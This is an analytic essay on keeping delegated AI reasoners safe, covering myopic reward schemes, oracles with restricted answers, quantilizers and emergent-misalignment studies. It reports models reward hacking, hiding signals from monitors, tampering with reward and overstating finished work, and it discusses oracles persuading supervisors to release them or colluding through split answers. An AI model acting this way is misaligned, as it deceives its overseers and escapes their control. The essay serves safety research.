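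Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questioned the assumption that very capable AI has to resemble a single mind with goals. He proposed thinking of it as a growing range of services, each doing something a customer wants with bounded time and resources. Some services might be agents, but progress wouldn't depend on them, because research and development consists largely of narrow technical tasks that separate systems can do. Drexler saw danger in a system that improves itself without guidance, picks up broad knowledge of the world and forms long-range goals. He considered it safer for learning systems to start with very little knowledge and receive only the specialised knowledge their task needs.

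The foundation could use one service to check each proposal's statistics, another to predict its costs and another to estimate how many patients would benefit. These services would have little occasion to reconsider their values. But someone has to compare a cheap treatment for many mild cases with an expensive one for a few severe cases. If the foundation makes this comparison itself, it hasn't delegated the judgement. If a service makes it, that service has a broad question to answer, even if the other services have narrow ones.

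Current language models also differ from Drexler's specialised learners. The same model, with the same broad knowledge, may check statistics in one task and discuss the meaning of life in another.

### Reward that stops early

A stricter approach is to ensure that a reasoner has nothing to gain beyond its task. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent called BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets no reward for the remaining steps.

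BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximize its reward in the current episode. While the door is shut, it can't affect the outside world, and by the time the door opens, its reward is settled. It therefore gains nothing from power outside the room, even if it knows how to get it. An ordinary reward-maximizer would gain a great deal, because if it controlled the world, it could give itself full reward for the rest of its life.

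However, BoMAI has to learn how its surroundings work, and it could learn something slightly wrong. All its experience fits both the theory that its reward is the number the operator enters and the theory that its reward is the number stored in a certain memory cell of the computer. If BoMAI believed the memory-cell theory, it might trick the operator into starting something outside that would later alter the cell.

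Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalizing theories that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory that needs *ℓ* memory cells gets a starting weight proportional to β^*ℓ*, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, ten extra cells reduce the starting weight to about a thousandth. To predict rewards that depend on events outside the room, BoMAI would have to track the outside world during the episode, which should take more memory than tracking the room.

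"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" proves that BoMAI will probably become unambitious and stay that way. As β approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that, from some episode onward, BoMAI will always use a theory in which it can't raise its current reward by affecting the outside world. In the long run, BoMAI also earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who takes over for whole episodes while BoMAI is still learning.

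The proof of unambitiousness assumes that any sufficiently accurate theory of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the true one. In partial support, Cohen and colleagues found that successful game-playing agents used more memory in larger environments. BoMAI must also consider the true theory of its environment from the start. This means considering something like every possible computer program, so nobody could run it. The result covers only the long run. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, gives only informal arguments about the period before BoMAI becomes unambitious.

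The proof's biggest limitation for value change is that BoMAI's goal is fixed by definition. BoMAI maximizes the current episode's reward in every episode, and no argument can change that. The proof shows that an agent with this fixed goal would eventually have no use for outside power, but it gives no reason to expect that a reasoner whose goals can change would keep such a goal.

BoMAI also has an incentive to give convincing answers whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people who discover a faulty answer can learn from it and use the next episode to ask for the best argument against a new proposal. That seems reasonable for a cancer treatment, which people can test. But if the answer is a moral judgement, the operator may leave the room convinced and never discover that it was wrong.

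Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply a similar idea to the training of real models. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose each action for its immediate reward plus all the later rewards it can expect. With MONA, it learns to maximize only

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the step leads to.

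MONA is meant to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a system earns high reward in a way its designers don't want. Some hacks need an early step that prepares a later one. With MONA, the later gain doesn't count toward the early step, so training doesn't reinforce that step unless it looks useful to the overseer.

The Google DeepMind researchers compared the two kinds of training in three experiments. In one, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write tests that were too easy. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned a lower reward but wrote better code.

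Another experiment used invented loan applications. The system had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

With ordinary training, the system learned to pass on the nationality secretly. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing (the average penalty was below 0.002 out of 1). But in one example, the system described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and its decisions depended on such differences. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance fell sharply. With MONA, the system scored about as well as it could without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality made no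 difference.

The remaining experiment was a simple grid game in which the system was supposed to push one box into a hole. It earned 1 point per box and lost 0.01 for every step. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Systems that learned to plan far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole. Even a 20-step detour would lose only 0.2 points, while the second box earned 1. With MONA, the system pushed in one box and finished.

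The overseer's approval must not depend on actual results. In a variant of the loan experiment, the overseer let a fixed model make each decision and approved the rewritten text if the decision turned out well. The hidden signals returned, because text with the right tone now earned approval. Farquhar and colleagues expect that letting a more capable predictor decide approval could cause the same problem. For example, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal and bet on a high score, and the overseer would reward the signal without knowing it was there.

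Under MONA, the foundation's directors would approve each step of the reasoning before they know where it leads. This resembles the test for an endorsed change, applied one step at a time. However, a hundred steps that each look sensible can end in a conclusion that the directors would have rejected at the start, and they would then have to decide whether to trust their original judgement or their approval of each step. Each step also has to be small enough for them to assess, so MONA would give almost no protection if a month of private thought counted as a single step.

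MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step, such as telling a reviewer what they want to hear. It removes an incentive that ordinary training would create, but a model may have goals from other sources. MONA may also prevent good surprises. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move against Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder, and Farquhar and colleagues think a system trained with MONA would be unlikely to find such a move. In moral thinking, an insight that first looks like a mistake could be what the principal was hoping for. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for present systems because they think the danger is still too small to justify its drawbacks.

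### Predicting instead of acting

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a *Scientist AI* that would be intelligent but have no goals and do almost nothing except answer questions. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and ways to act on the world, and that removing any one of these would prevent most kinds of loss of control. The Scientist AI would form theories to explain its data and then estimate the probability that a given answer is true, without keeping any memory from one question to the next.

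Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a more formal version. The training data distinguishes facts from people's statements. If someone writes that they will do anything to stay alive, the system learns that a person wrote this, and has to explain the statement instead of imitating it. Training also never rewards a prediction for what happens after people use it, so it doesn't directly encourage the system to steer events.

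Their safety argument is that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialized predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. For example, if *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

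Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers about safety, or very large errors. They expect *C* to be small because training never rewards the harm. Both claims rest on argument rather than measurement, and the bound doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, or agents that people build around the predictor. A user could make such an agent simply by repeatedly asking the predictor what someone with a certain goal would do next, and then doing it.

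A Scientist AI could help the foundation predict how many patients each programme would cure, but it would help much less in deciding what counts as a benefit. The system can treat "torture is wrong" as something a person said, and everyone can agree on whether the person said it. But if there is also a fact about whether torture is wrong, Bengio and colleagues don't guarantee that the system would find it.

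The directors could instead ask what they would conclude after a hundred years of reflection. A predictor could at least try to answer this, because it is a question about people. But it brings back the problem with Christiano's simulated person. If a century of thought would turn the directors into fanatics, an accurate, honest prediction would give the fanatics' answer. The foundation would then be acting on changed values, even though the predictor has no values that could change.

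### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues found that further training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security flaws, can make it misbehave on unrelated tasks. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. In one test, the model gave no misaligned answers before this training, but 40.7% of its answers were misaligned afterward. Its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. A company that wanted a financial specialist could therefore end up with a model that was worse in other areas too.

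Training on a narrow task doesn't always change a model's values. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that only 2 of 12 open models consistently became misaligned, and that the effect tended to be stronger in larger models. The models learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping the training early prevented misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of the performance on the task. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the damage varied between questions, and that the model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted which answers would get worse.

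According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the percentages also change substantially when researchers score the same answers with different judges or thresholds, and they don't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Some remedies only hide the misalignment, so the model passes the standard tests but still misbehaves when something in its prompt triggers it.

Learning to cheat for a reward during training, known as *reward hacking*, can also lead a model to misbehave in other ways. Anthropic reported this effect in late 2025, and *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced it in a simple open environment. Making the environment harder to cheat in reduced the misalignment. So did *inoculation prompting*, in which the training instructions permit or request the cheating, so that the model doesn't learn to associate it with breaking rules.

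The researchers also trained the model on invented documents to give it a belief that should have protected it from becoming misaligned. Tests of its behaviour suggested that it had acquired the belief, but reward hacking still made it more misaligned. This is a reason for a principal not to rely much on what a reasoner appears to believe before a long task.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes training a much larger model, about the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus, in 80 environments where the researchers knew it could cheat. In simulated tests, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. But it seemed to pursue only the current episode's reward, and it behaved well in tests with no clear grader.

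Hacker-Opus therefore had nearly the same short-term goal as BoMAI, but it was not confined to a sealed room. It apparently had no long-term plans, but it would attack a computer if that raised its score. A short-term goal gives little protection unless the model's means of achieving it are also limited.

### When the reasoner is only thinking

In all these experiments, training changed the models' parameters. Reading and thinking don't change parameters, so the results don't show that a month spent reading insecure code would make a reasoner malicious.

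They matter for how the foundation obtains its reasoner. If the foundation turns a general model into a medical specialist, and some of the training examples reward careless or flattering assessments, the specialist's values may already be worse when the deliberation begins. The same could happen if a developer regularly retrains the reasoner on its recent work. The narrow subject would not prevent the change in either case.

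Whether thinking about a narrow task can change a reasoner's values depends largely on why narrow training has broad effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes several rival explanations. The training may strengthen a misaligned persona that the model already has, the model may respond to the intention or context that the examples imply, or the cause may lie in the training process. If training is the cause, a reasoner that is thinking but not being trained should be safe from this effect. But if the model already has the persona, something other than training might bring it out.

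*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the persona explanation. The researchers identified a small set of patterns in a model's internal activity that were connected with the misalignment. After ordinary narrow training on bad examples, 27.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. When the researchers removed these patterns throughout the training, none were misaligned. They also added the patterns to a model without the bad training while it was answering questions, leaving its parameters unchanged. That model became broadly misaligned, and its misalignment increased with the strength of the added patterns.

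A model can therefore become broadly misaligned without any training. But the researchers altered its internal activity directly, and a book or a long chain of reasoning may never have such a strong effect. The closest evidence from ordinary text is Vaid's experiment, in which agents that had seen a cheating solution accepted were about twice as likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation. The cheating spread only from one programming problem to another, which is a much smaller jump than from programming to ethics. If text can bring out a bad persona, starting a new conversation should remove it, unless the notes carried over bring it back.

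The persona explanation also suggests that limiting what a reasoner knows may protect its values better than limiting what it is asked. A system that has learned only about protein structures probably has no human-like persona. This supports Drexler's idea of learners that start almost empty. Bengio and colleagues likewise think narrow agents, such as ones that drive cars or run drug-discovery equipment, might be safe enough if their abilities are sufficiently limited. But a system that knows only about proteins can't judge how bad a patient's pain is.

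### Large tasks that are hard to check

A narrow task can also make a reasoner behave better without affecting its values. Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) describes his experience with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. They did this mostly on tasks that were large or difficult, that fell outside ordinary software engineering, or that a program couldn't easily check. On some very hard tasks where cheating was close to what the model should have been doing, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time.

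In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program handled several jobs at once. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The tests passed because they still tested the old code. In its report, the model presented the old versions as a way to keep the program compatible. When he asked whether it had really made the change, it said it hadn't.

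Greenblatt guesses that these models had learned to appear successful, because training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded work that looked good. He doesn't think they had a coherent secret goal. If he is right, their values didn't change when they moved from a small task to a large one. On an easy-to-check task, a model that has learned to appear successful has to do the work properly. A principal who tests a reasoner on such tasks may therefore see only good behaviour and learn little about how it would handle a broad question.

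This is one person's account, and he was deliberately pushing the models to their limits. Large tasks also tend to be difficult and hard to check, so we can't tell from his experience which of these three traits matters most. Dividing the work into smaller tasks helped, as did using separate AI reviewers, though the reviewers sometimes accepted the misleading reports.

Anthropic has since released newer models. In April, Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year. But he thought it very likely that similar problems would remain in areas where human experts often disagree and checking an answer is not much easier than producing it. Most questions about values are of this kind, as is much of the safety research that developers may want to hand over to AI systems.

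### Which questions can be narrowed?

A mathematical proof need not depend on its author's values. If a program can check every step, a fanatic's proof is as good as anyone else's, provided it proves the statement people were interested in. This is true even if the prover's views on everything else changed while it was working.

Predictions that people can soon check against events are nearly as good. The foundation can ask how many patients a trial will recruit by June, then compare the answer with the actual number in June. If the reasoner skews its predictions in favour of programmes it likes, the foundation will eventually be able to see this in the reasoner's record.

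The foundation can sometimes take the value judgement out of a question. Suppose programme 7 would add 3,000 years of life, and programme 19 would spare patients 12,000 years of severe pain. The reasoner can report that programme 7 is better if adding a year of life is worth more than sparing patients four years of severe pain, and leave that judgement to the directors. A change in how the reasoner values pain then doesn't affect the report, as long as it reports the figures honestly.

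This gets harder as the question gets broader. With five kinds of benefit, the directors have to set four such exchange rates, and a small shift in any of them might change which option comes out best. The reasoner may also have to decide which benefits to include. If it has stopped caring about patients' dignity and leaves it off the list, the directors may never notice that there was a choice about whether to include it.

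Strategic judgements are even harder to divide up. Whether the foundation should spend its money now or save it for better treatments depends on what it values and on predictions that nobody can check for decades. A reasoner whose values have changed could affect the answer without writing anything false, by looking longer for evidence on one side than the other.

The directors may also be delegating the question because they don't know how many years without pain a year of life is worth, and hope the reasoner can work it out by thinking for a long time. Fixing the exchange rate in advance would stop the reasoner from drifting away from it, but also from discovering that the directors were wrong. If they leave the rate open, the reasoner has to do moral philosophy, even if it is in a sealed room and can only return a number from 1 to 32.

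## How much harm can a short answer carry?

Even a reasoner in a sealed room has to send out an answer to be useful. AI researchers call an AI system an *oracle* if its only permitted action is to answer questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, asked whether people could safely use an oracle much cleverer than themselves. They found that even such a limited system would be hard to control.

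Confinement, or *boxing*, can cut a system off from the internet and other machines, but its answers still reach people who can do what the system can't. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) repeats a 2012 warning that isolation offers little safety if the oracle's aims conflict with its users'. The oracle might bribe or persuade its users to release it, or give advice with side effects that eventually lead to its release. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, mention informal experiments in which one person played the oracle and tried to talk another, playing its supervisor, into letting it out. The people playing the oracle succeeded surprisingly often.

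If the foundation's reasoner can send only a number from 1 to 32, it has no such opportunity, but it can still choose the most harmful number.

### A list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke begin with a deliberately pessimistic model. Someone asks the oracle a question, and the oracle picks one of the outputs *o*₁, *o*₂, …, *o*ₙ or *e*. Most outputs end the run. Output *e* sets the oracle free and gives it the largest possible reward, so an oracle that maximizes reward will always choose *e*. They don't specify how *e* works, but it might be a brilliant argument or a blueprint with a hidden purpose. They assume that the oracle is clever enough to find it, because a design that is safe with such an oracle should also be safe with a weaker one.

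Their *low-bandwidth oracle* can answer only from a list that people have written and checked in advance. It would still choose *e* if it could, but *e* isn't on the list. For questions that need freer answers, they suggest estimating the length of the shortest harmful message and allowing only shorter ones. This is riskier because nobody has checked the individual messages beforehand. A short message can also refer to something long. For example, the single character "7" may commit the foundation to a 400-page plan.

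The oracle also needs a reason to answer well. In one of their examples, the list contains companies and the question is whose shares will do best over the next week. When the week is over, the oracle's reward is

(number of companies − rank of the chosen company) / (number of companies − 1).

With 32 companies, naming the best one earns 1, naming the second best earns about 0.97, and naming the worst earns nothing.

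The oracle must care only about the reward for its current answer. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are harmless one at a time and dangerous together. A reader commenting on *Oracle paper*, the post in which Armstrong announced the work, asked whether this just assumes that the AI will "play nice". Armstrong replied that developers give the oracle its goal, so in theory they can give it a goal that ends with the episode and also train it in episodes.

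This reply, like the proof about BoMAI, assumes a goal that never changes. If a delegated reasoner's goal expanded to cover later answers while it was thinking, the list would still restrict each answer, but nothing would stop the reasoner from planning several answers together.

### Paying for a comparison

If the foundation funds programme 7 and it goes well, the directors still won't know whether programme 19 would have gone better. For nearly the same problem, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice along with another project picked at random from the list, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The directors can judge what is better entirely subjectively, so they don't have to write down a formula.

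This costs the foundation a second grant. It also delays the reward until there are results to compare, which in medicine could take ten years. Any long-delayed reward gives the reasoner a stake in what happens in the meantime. The foundation could settle the reward after a year, but then the reasoner would favour programmes that look good early.

Armstrong's *Contest* (2019) offered $1,000 in prizes for useful questions to put to an oracle, and gave a larger version of this example, with a million AI safety projects and a comparison after one year. It also pointed out that restricting answers prevents users from clarifying what they mean in a long discussion with the oracle. The foundation's reasoner, for instance, couldn't ask how much weight to give to pain unless that question was on the list.

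### Answers that make themselves true

An oracle's answer can change the outcome it predicts. If it says a share will rise, people who trust it buy the share and push up the price. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* notes that an AI with no awareness of its own situation could produce such a self-fulfilling prophecy, so the problem doesn't depend on bad intentions.

Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a question suitable if the answer doesn't depend on whether anyone hears it. They also accept questions that are *top answer preserving*, meaning that the best answer when the oracle stays silent is still the best answer when it speaks. Their list of possible answers includes a blank one to represent silence.

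Suppose the foundation asks which programme will succeed. If the reasoner says nothing, programme 7 has a 30% chance of success and programme 19 has a 20% chance. An endorsement brings in money and staff. If it adds 40 percentage points to the chances of whichever programme the reasoner names, 7 would reach 70% and 19 would reach 60%. Programme 7 is the best answer with or without the endorsement's effect, so the question is top answer preserving. But perhaps programme 19 is on a fashionable subject, and an endorsement would attract enough other donors to raise its chances to 80%. The reasoner then earns more by naming 19, although 7 is more likely to succeed without an endorsement.

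According to Armstrong and O'Rourke, the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. These questions also make the oracle's track record unreliable evidence for a principal worried about value change. A reasoner that has come to favour programmes that enlarge the role of AI in medicine could keep naming them, and its endorsements would keep making them succeed, so it would have an excellent record after ten years.

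One solution is the counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only when nobody sees its answer. If the oracle instead chooses from a short list, the principal accepts that the answer may influence events and relies on the small number of options to limit the harm.

### The simplest bound

Let *D*ᵢ be the event that acting on answer *i* would lead to disaster. Suppose the foundation has checked each of the 2^*k* answers on its list and believes that each has at most a probability *p* of being disastrous in a way the check missed. Assume, as the worst case, that the reasoner knows exactly which answers are disastrous and will choose one if it can.

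It succeeds only if the list contains at least one disastrous answer. The chance of this is at most the sum of the separate chances:

P(*D*₁ or *D*₂ or … ) ≤ P(*D*₁) + P(*D*₂) + … ≤ 2^*k* × *p*.

The answers don't have to be independent. If two of them would be disastrous for the same reason, the sum counts that reason twice, so the real risk is lower than the bound.

Someone who picked a number at random would cause a disaster with probability at most *p*. The reasoner's knowledge and hostility can therefore raise that bound by at most a factor of 2^*k*, which doubles with every extra bit.

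| Bits | Possible answers | Bound if *p* is one in a million | Bound if *p* is one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0002% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 32 | 0.0032% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | none |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3.3% | none |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | none | none |

"None" means that the formula gives more than 100%, but a hostile reasoner could still fail. For example, if the million or so answers in the bottom row were independent, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of being disastrous, the list would contain a disastrous one about 65% of the time. Armstrong's million safety projects amount to almost exactly 20 bits, so *p* would have to be much smaller than one in a million to give any guarantee for a list of that length.

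A principal can also set the risk it will accept and work out the maximum answer length from that. If the accepted risk is one in a thousand and *p* is one in a million, the answer can be at most nine bits long.

The same argument works for amounts of harm. If each of the 32 programmes has an expected hidden harm of at most $1,000, then even a reasoner that always finds the worst one causes an expected harm of at most $32,000.

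This bound doesn't depend on the hazard rate. The reasoner could think for an hour or a subjective century, and could end up with any values, and the five-bit bound would still be 0.0032%. This makes a short answer attractive for questions that need long thought, where a time limit would make the answer worse. But it helps only if the answers on the list are nearly harmless, whoever chooses among them. Christiano's simulated person also returns a single number, but a powerful AI then does whatever maximizes that number.

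### Choosing among ordinary actions

A principal can rely on the fact that most of what people ordinarily do is not disastrous, instead of checking a list. Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, mentioned earlier as a way of limiting optimization, uses this idea. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, explains that a quantilizer starts with a probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a human would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by their expected usefulness for its goal, then picks at random from the best fraction *q*.

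For example, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 picks from the top tenth of ordinary actions. It drops the other nine tenths, so each action in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely as before, and no action becomes more than ten times as likely. Its expected cost therefore can't be more than ten times the expected cost of ordinary behaviour. In general,

expected cost ≤ ordinary expected cost / *q*.

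The factor is 100 when *q* = 0.01 and 32 when *q* = 1/32, which is the same as for a five-bit answer. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee does better at the goal.

The foundation could use this method even if it didn't trust the reasoner to pick at random. Suppose it collects 3,200 research plans written by ordinary scientists, and about one plan in a million would be disastrous. The reasoner ranks the plans, and the foundation draws one of the top 100 at random. On average, the collection contains 0.0032 disastrous plans. If there is one, a hostile reasoner will put it in the top 100, but it then has only a one in a hundred chance of being drawn. The risk is 0.0032/100, or 0.0032%, the same as with a checked list of 32.

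The reasoner wrote none of these plans, so even though each might be hundreds of pages long, the risk depends on how much the reasoner can do by selecting among them. The directors still have to throw away the rest of the ranking unread, because the choice and order of the top 100 plans could carry a great deal of information.

A common way of using language models relies on selection without an explicit limit on it. The system generates *N* answers, discards those that a safety filter rejects and returns the one with the highest score. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyse what happens when the filter is imperfect. Suppose that a fraction *ε* of the answers are unsafe, get past the filter and score higher than every safe answer. The system then returns an unsafe one with probability

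1 − (1 − *ε*)^*N*.

If *ε* is 1%, this is about 63% for 100 answers and 99% for 500. The user sees only one answer, but the risk grows with the number of answers the system compared. For small risks, the formula is close to *Nε*, so comparing 32 answers multiplies the risk by about 32.

Wachi and colleagues show that limiting the concentration of the selection keeps the risk bounded however many answers the system generates. Their measure *C* is the average, over the answers it returns, of how many times likelier selection has made that answer. If a fraction *κ* of the answers that pass the filter are unsafe, the chance of returning an unsafe one is at most

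*κ* + √((*C* − 1)*κ*(1 − *κ*)).

With *κ* at one in a million and *C* at 32, the bound is about 0.56%. A quantilizer with *q* = 1/32 also has a *C* of 32, but its bound is lower, at 0.0032%, because its limit applies to every answer and not just on average. None of these methods removes unsafe answers that were already common among those that passed the filter.

Quantilizers need fairly strong assumptions too. The essay *when to use quantilization* explains that the guarantee covers only actions that the ordinary distribution includes. If the reasoner invents a plan that no scientist would have written, the guarantee does not limit how bad it could be. The essay argues for relying on ordinary actions because a teacher may forget to tell an AI about some possible failures, but is unlikely to leave out the mistakes that the teacher often makes.

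The guarantee also assumes that the effects missing from the AI's goal are costs. Ordinary science occasionally produces something like penicillin, which nobody would have predicted when ranking plans. If the reasoner ranks plans by expected publications, the top 100 might contain fewer of these surprises than an ordinary sample would. The foundation would then lose a large benefit that its calculation left out. The essay finds that if hidden effects can be both enormously good and enormously bad, only plain imitation of ordinary behaviour has a guarantee.

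### Where does *p* come from?

Both approaches depend on knowing that a typical answer is very unlikely to be disastrous. A principal relying on experience alone would need about three million similar cases without a disaster to be 95% confident that the chance of one is below one in a million. The foundation might find that many past decisions about routine medical grants, but nobody has that many past cases of new theories of ethics or plans for governing advanced AI.

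Checking the answers directly is another way to keep *p* low, and it works best with short lists. If an expert needs a day to check each answer, 32 answers take about a month, while the roughly one million answers that 20 bits can specify take almost 2,900 years. The expert also has to think of a possible harm in order to check for it. A list of molecules might pass every known test for toxicity and still include one that damages the ozone layer.

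The estimate can also be wrong if the reasoner influences the list. Suppose some of the 32 applicants wrote their proposals with help from the same AI model that now ranks them. The foundation's figure for *p* might be correct for proposals by ordinary scientists, but it wouldn't apply to a proposal that one copy of the model wrote for another copy to choose. A principal therefore has to control who writes the options as well as how many there are.

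### One bit and large stakes

In the table, a one-bit answer has the lowest risk, but only because the table gives each answer the same small *p*. Suppose a laboratory asks whether its new AI system is safe enough to run without monitoring, and there is a 30% chance that it isn't. If the laboratory will follow the reasoner's advice, a hostile reasoner has a 30% chance of causing a disaster with the one-bit answer "yes".

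A commenter on *Contest* described a similar failure when the oracle picks from a list of proposed actions. Suppose a hostile AI is about to emerge elsewhere, and one action on the list would stop it. The oracle could recommend a different action, under which the hostile AI takes over and gives the oracle its maximum reward. One wrong recommendation is enough, so the oracle never has to persuade anyone or send a secret message. It doesn't even need long-term goals if the takeover happens before its reward is due.

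Many of the questions people most want to delegate have this form. They may be choosing between only two policies, but they ask because one could be a terrible mistake. The principal can make such a question safer by changing what it does with the answer. For example, the laboratory could treat "yes" as permission to begin a month of further tests, so that a false "yes" wastes a month instead of causing a disaster. The tests would then have to catch whatever the reasoner concealed.

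### Answers that add up

A single five-bit answer has limited use, so a principal will probably ask more questions. If every answer is safe or dangerous on its own, the risks add. With *p* at one in a million, the foundation could ask 31 five-bit questions before the total risk exceeded one in a thousand.

But answers can also interact. Suppose the foundation has a list of 32 drugs, each safe on its own. It asks one reasoner to pick a drug for a trial and another to pick a second drug to give to the same patients. Some of the 496 possible pairs may be lethal, and checking the drugs one at a time would not reveal this.

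Armstrong and O'Rourke give a more abstract version. A principal believes any message of up to five bits is safe, but wants the answer to a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. It asks one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. The combined message may be unsafe even though each half is within the limit. If the principal can't judge the first half without the second, the two oracles can each supply part of a dangerous message and both collect their reward when it works.

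When answers interact, the bound has to count every possible sequence of answers. Four five-bit answers make 2^20 possible sequences, so a one-in-a-million chance of disaster per sequence no longer gives any bound. Keeping the total risk to one in a thousand limits the answers to nine bits altogether, so the foundation could ask only one five-bit question, compared with 31 if the answers were independent. Repeated use weakens quantilizers in the same way. After four choices with *q* = 1/32, a particular sequence may be about a million times as likely as in ordinary behaviour. MIRI's announcement also reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

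In chess, the bits in short answers add up quickly. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposes studying games in which a player gets advice from an oracle that may be hostile. A typical position offers around 30 legal moves, so each piece of advice carries about five bits, or roughly 200 bits over 40 moves. The player can look at every suggestion before following it, and most bad suggestions would not lose the game at once. But a hostile oracle that plays much better than the player could still suggest moves that look reasonable and lead to a lost position. The paper describes oracles as only moderately promising and likely to work for a short time at best.

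Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is for the principal to check each answer, give the reward and shut the oracle down before starting another for the next answer. An oracle that cares only about its own reward then has nothing to gain from a later disaster. This requires questions whose parts people can check separately. For example, the first of two drugs can at least go through its own trial, but the first five bits of an unfamiliar ten-bit code mean nothing on their own.

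Keeping the oracles apart may not stop them from cooperating. A reader of the *Oracle paper* post pointed out that an oracle might treat its own choice as evidence of what similar oracles have chosen. If it gives a harmful answer, it can expect that others in its position did too, and that one of them may be about to free it. Two copies of one model could therefore supply matching halves of a dangerous message without communicating.

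Whether this would happen with delegated reasoners depends partly on how their values change. Suppose each of two fresh copies has a one-in-ten chance of an unendorsed change in its values. If the changes are random and independent, both copies change only one time in a hundred, and even then they may want different things. But if the question pushes every copy in the same direction, the chance that both change is close to one in ten, and they probably want the same thing. Splitting an answer between copies therefore protects much better against random drift than against a corrupting argument that all of them will find.

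### Silence, timing and decimal places

A reasoner can convey information without writing anything. If it may decline to answer, the foundation's list has 33 entries instead of 32, and a refusal could be as harmful as a number. If refusing every proposal would end a vaccine programme, the directors need to check that outcome as carefully as the others.

The time at which an answer arrives can also carry information. If the directors can see to the nearest minute when an answer arrives during a one-hour run, each of the 32 numbers can arrive at any of 60 times. The timing adds almost six bits to the five-bit answer, for a total of almost eleven. The foundation can avoid this by releasing every answer at a fixed time. The same care applies to anything else that the reasoner controls and others can observe, such as how much computing power it uses, and to notes for its next run if anyone or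 anything will read them.

A numerical answer can carry more information than it appears to. A probability given to three decimal places has 1,001 possible values, or about ten bits, whereas one rounded to the nearest 5% has 21 values and carries fewer than five bits. The Scientist AI predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose would give probabilities, and could add the statements it had considered as an explanation. It would also withhold an answer if it predicted that answering, rather than staying silent, would increase the odds of harm by more than a set amount. This is a sensible precaution, but a user who gets no answer to a question about a virus can infer that the answer is probably dangerous.

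Bengio and colleagues rely for safety on training meant to keep a bad motive from forming, not on short answers. They describe earlier work on oracles as mostly trying to contain a superintelligence that already existed.

### A changed reasoner with a short answer

Restricting a reasoner to a narrow output doesn't keep its values from changing. It can become a fanatic on the first day of a month-long run and spend the rest of the month looking for the number that best serves its cause.

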